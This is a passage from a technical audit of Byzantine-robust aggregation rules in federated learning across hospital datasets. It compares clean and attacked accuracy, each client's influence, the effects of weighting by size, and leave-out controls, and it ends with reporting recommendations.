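| Skin images | Six centres, from 53.4% (centre 0) to 1.9% (centre 5) | Linear layer on fixed features | Accuracy averaged over classes |

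The eight rules are Mean, Median, TrimmedMean, Krum, MultiKrum, GeoMed, CC and Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims each coordinate. Every rule except Krum, which returns a single update, has an unweighted version and one that weights hospitals by their number of training examples. Every hospital took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair of hospitals where the aggregation rules allowed it. There were 54,214 training runs in total, usually with 20 random seeds per setting.

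Some methods need more clients than a small federation has. Krum and MultiKrum need at least 2M + 3 clients to tolerate M attackers, or five for a single attacker, so they have no guarantee with four hospitals. Bulyan needs 4M + 3, or seven, so it can't be used on any of the three datasets. With four clients and an assumed M of 1, TrimmedMean averages the two middle values in each coordinate, which makes it identical to Median.

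### Clean runs with the defence switched on

The next table shows results, on a scale of 0 to 100, with every hospital honest and an assumed M of 1. Each dataset has its own measure, so values can be compared only within a column pair.

| Rule | Heart | Heart, weighted | Breast cancer | Breast cancer, weighted | Skin | Skin, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 54.8 |
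| Median | 72.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 44.3 | 48.9 |
| TrimmedMean | 72.8 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| GeoMed | 70.1 | 74.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| CC | 73.4 | 74.7 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 54.6 |
| Krum | – | – | 69.0 | – | 23.2 | – |
| MultiKrum | – | – | 81.2 | 81.8 | 48.0 | 52.7 |

On skin images, unweighted Median scores 5.3 points lower than Mean, and Krum scores 26.4 points lower. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.7 points either side, so chance does not explain these gaps. The ranking is similar to that in the 2023 study's clean runs on non-IID data, but the losses for Median and GeoMed are far smaller here.

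CC performs almost as well as Mean. Malkani set CC's radius from the typical distance between honest updates and the previous aggregate, and changed it only for a clear gain on validation data. The 2023 study does not report its radius. CC did clip updates in Malkani's tests, and on skin images this reduced centre 0's influence to 0.83 times what it would have been under Mean.

On the heart data, Median beats Mean by 1.9 points, probably because it reduces Switzerland's outsized influence, which has little to do with robustness. Unweighted Mean gives Switzerland a quarter of the influence, although it has only 6.2% of the training patients and a similarly small share of the test patients. Median reduces this to about 12%, which is closer to Switzerland's share of patients. Weighting by size corrects the imbalance directly, and weighted Mean scores 74.3, higher than unweighted Median.

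### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani measured each hospital's share of the aggregate and divided it by the share the hospital would have under Mean. For Median, a hospital's share is the fraction of coordinates for which it supplies the value that the rule returns. A result of 1 means that the hospital has the same influence as under Mean, and 0 means that it has none.

Unweighted Median, TrimmedMean, GeoMed and CC reduced the influence of hospitals whose updates were far from the rest, regardless of the hospitals' size. On the heart data, the smallest hospital, Switzerland, had an influence of 0.49 under Median. On the skin images, the largest, centre 0, had an influence of 0.48, so it supplied about 8% of the aggregate although it holds more than half the images.

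The influence went to hospitals whose updates were near the middle. Centre 5, with 351 training images, had about 1.6 times its normal influence under Median and GeoMed. Under GeoMed, accuracy on Centre 5's test images rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, while average accuracy over the whole test set fell. Krum had a stronger effect on the breast cancer data, where it picked the update from Canada, which had 40 training patients, in about 73% of cases, or 4.4 times Canada's normal share.

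Weighting by size can leave a small hospital with no influence on the result. A weighted median sorts the values and returns the first one at which the running total of weights reaches one half. For Switzerland to supply that value on the heart data, the hospitals below it would need a combined weight between 43.8% and 50%. The other hospitals' weights are 40.9%, 35.4% and 17.5%, and no combination of them falls in that range, so Switzerland never decides a coordinate, whatever it sends. The audit measured its influence as exactly zero. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8% under weighted Median and 69.8% under unweighted Median, even though the weighted version had better average accuracy.

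### When one client holds more than half the weight

On skin images, weighted Median always returns centre 0's update, because the weights of the other five centres add up to only 0.466. For each coordinate, weighted Median sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of weights reaches one half. If centre 0 sends 100 and the others send values near 1, the total is still 0.466 before centre 0's value is counted, so the result is 100. If centre 0 sends −100, its value comes first and its weight alone exceeds one half, so the result is −100.

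Weighted GeoMed has the same flaw. Moving the result a distance d away from centre 0's update adds 0.534·d to the weighted sum of distances. Shorter distances to the other centres' updates can reduce the sum by at most 0.466·d, so the minimum stays at centre 0's update.

This causes harm even when centre 0 is honest. Accuracy on centre 1's own images was 74.3% under weighted Mean but 43.1% under weighted Median and GeoMed. Centres 1 to 5 had almost no influence under the latter two rules, so leaving the federation changed their results by less than one point.

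If centre 0 attacks, it controls the model. Weighted CC does not copy centre 0's update, but it still fails because centre 0 can shift the aggregate by up to 0.534τ, where τ is the clipping radius, while all the honest centres together can shift it back by at most 0.466τ.

Weighting clients by size can increase the damage from an attack even when the attacker holds well under half of the total weight. On the breast cancer data, the Northeast region has 28.6% of the patients, and its attack did 6.9 points of damage under unweighted GeoMed and 14.5 under weighted GeoMed. Malkani recommends choosing which updates or values to keep by counting clients, then applying the weights only to what remains. Weighted TrimmedMean and weighted MultiKrum work this way, and they lost 3.0 and 1.7 points when centre 0 attacked. All weighted rules also rely on hospitals to report their size honestly, and an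 attacker could lie.

### Separating the attack from the missing data

A hospital that turns Byzantine harms the model twice, because it sends bad updates and stops sending good ones. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained a third model for each case, with the attacking hospital left out and everyone else honest:

total change = (left out − clean) + (attacked − left out)

The first bracket is the loss from the hospital's absence, and the second is the damage from its attack. The left-out hospital still draws its random batches but doesn't train on them, so the other hospitals' batches stay the same in all three runs. This does not hold for noise attacks, because they use the same random numbers as the batch draws.

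The table shows changes in points when the largest hospital attacks, averaged over the attacks other than ALIE.

| Attacker | Rule | Loss from absence | Damage by attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −15.4 |
| Cleveland | Weighted Mean | −1.9 | −15.7 | −17.6 |
| Cleveland | Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −18.8 |
| Cleveland | Weighted Median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −8.8 |
| Skin centre 0 | Mean | −10.6 | −8.5 | −19.1 |
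| Skin centre 0 | Median | −7.5 | −3.8 | −11.3 |
| Skin centre 0 | Weighted Median | −11.4 | −25.1 | −36.5 |
| Skin centre 0 | CC | −10.4 | −2.9 | −13.3 |

Median loses 18.8 points when Cleveland attacks, which is more than Mean loses. But it loses 19.1 points in a control run that simply removes Cleveland, so the attack adds no measurable damage.

For weighted Median on skin images, the attack itself causes most of the drop in score. The clean model scores 48.9. Without centre 0 it would score 37.5, because the five remaining centres share the weight and none has more than half. With centre 0 attacking, it scores 12.4, about the same as random guessing among the eight classes.

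The heart results suggest that much of the loss from absence depends on the aggregation rule, although Malkani calls this loss unavoidable. When Cleveland leaves, Hungary, the VA hospital and Switzerland remain under every rule, but the loss is 19.1 points under Median, 8.2 under Mean and 1.9 under weighted Mean. In the control for weighted Median, Hungary holds 59.9% of the remaining weight and so determines the result alone, and the loss is only 4.5 points. The remaining data were therefore enough for a fairly good model, and Median lost most of its 19.1 points because of how it combined the three hospitals' contributions.

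The control also does not change the accuracy that patients would get. On the heart data, unweighted Mean reached 64.3% averaged over attacks and attackers, and the unweighted robust rules reached 64.1% to 65.0%. On skin images, Mean lost 9.4 points on average and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. Median starts 5.3 points behind Mean there, so it would end up at about 39% to 42%, compared with 40% for Mean. CC starts level with Mean, so its smaller loss leaves it more accurate.

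### Why ALIE disappears with one attacker

The breakdown leaves out ALIE because, in this audit, ALIE's attack vector includes the attacker's own honest update. The attack therefore puts back some of the data that the control removes, which could make the attacked model look up to 24.9 points better relative to the control.

With a single attacker, the standard ALIE formula does not produce an attack at all. Among six clients, a majority is four, so the attacker needs three honest clients beyond it. The original version of the formula then gives

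Φ(z) = (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, so z = 0

For four clients the fraction is (4 − 2)/4, which is also one half. It is one half with one attacker among any even number of clients, including 20. Small federations run into this problem because they can seldom tolerate more than one attacker. With two attackers among six clients, the fraction is 4/6 and z is about 0.43.

Malkani therefore added a version with z fixed at 1. In a study that used only the formula, every rule would have appeared to withstand the attack, but only because the update was harmless.

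### What a comparison must report

These results, together with the gaps in the 2023 study, suggest a minimum for any comparison of robust rules:

- The assumed M, in clean runs as well as under attack. On skin images, TrimmedMean scored 3.1 points below Mean in clean runs with an assumed M of 1. In the 2023 study the two were almost equal, probably because TrimmedMean trimmed nothing.
- How the authors tuned the training, the rules and the attacks. At FLamby's published learning rate for the breast cancer data, ten of 20 clean runs with Mean collapsed on validation data, so a test at that rate would have said little about the rules. Malkani lowered it from 0.1 to 0.003.
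- Results on several partitions. Median's average under attack on CIFAR-10 was 10.0% at alpha = 0.1 in the 2023 study and 61.0% at alpha = 0.5 in FLPoison, and with one split each, neither study can show where between them the rule fails. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, also ask for a direct measure of how far the clients' distributions differ, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This would help because equal values of alpha can describe different splits.
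- Repeated runs and their spread. With FLamby's original settings, five runs of Mean on the breast cancer data had an average concordance index of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A single run could have supported almost any conclusion.
- Accuracy for each class or client. On the heart data, ALIE with z = 1 was the mildest attack on average, and under Mean it left the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy almost unchanged. Under Median, that hospital lost 9.5 points.
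- A leave-out control whenever attackers hold data that the clean run uses. Without one, Median's 11.3-point drop on skin images looks like damage by the attacker, although the attack accounts for only 3.8 points. Artificial splits can avoid the problem by dividing the data among the honest clients only, as ByzFL does.
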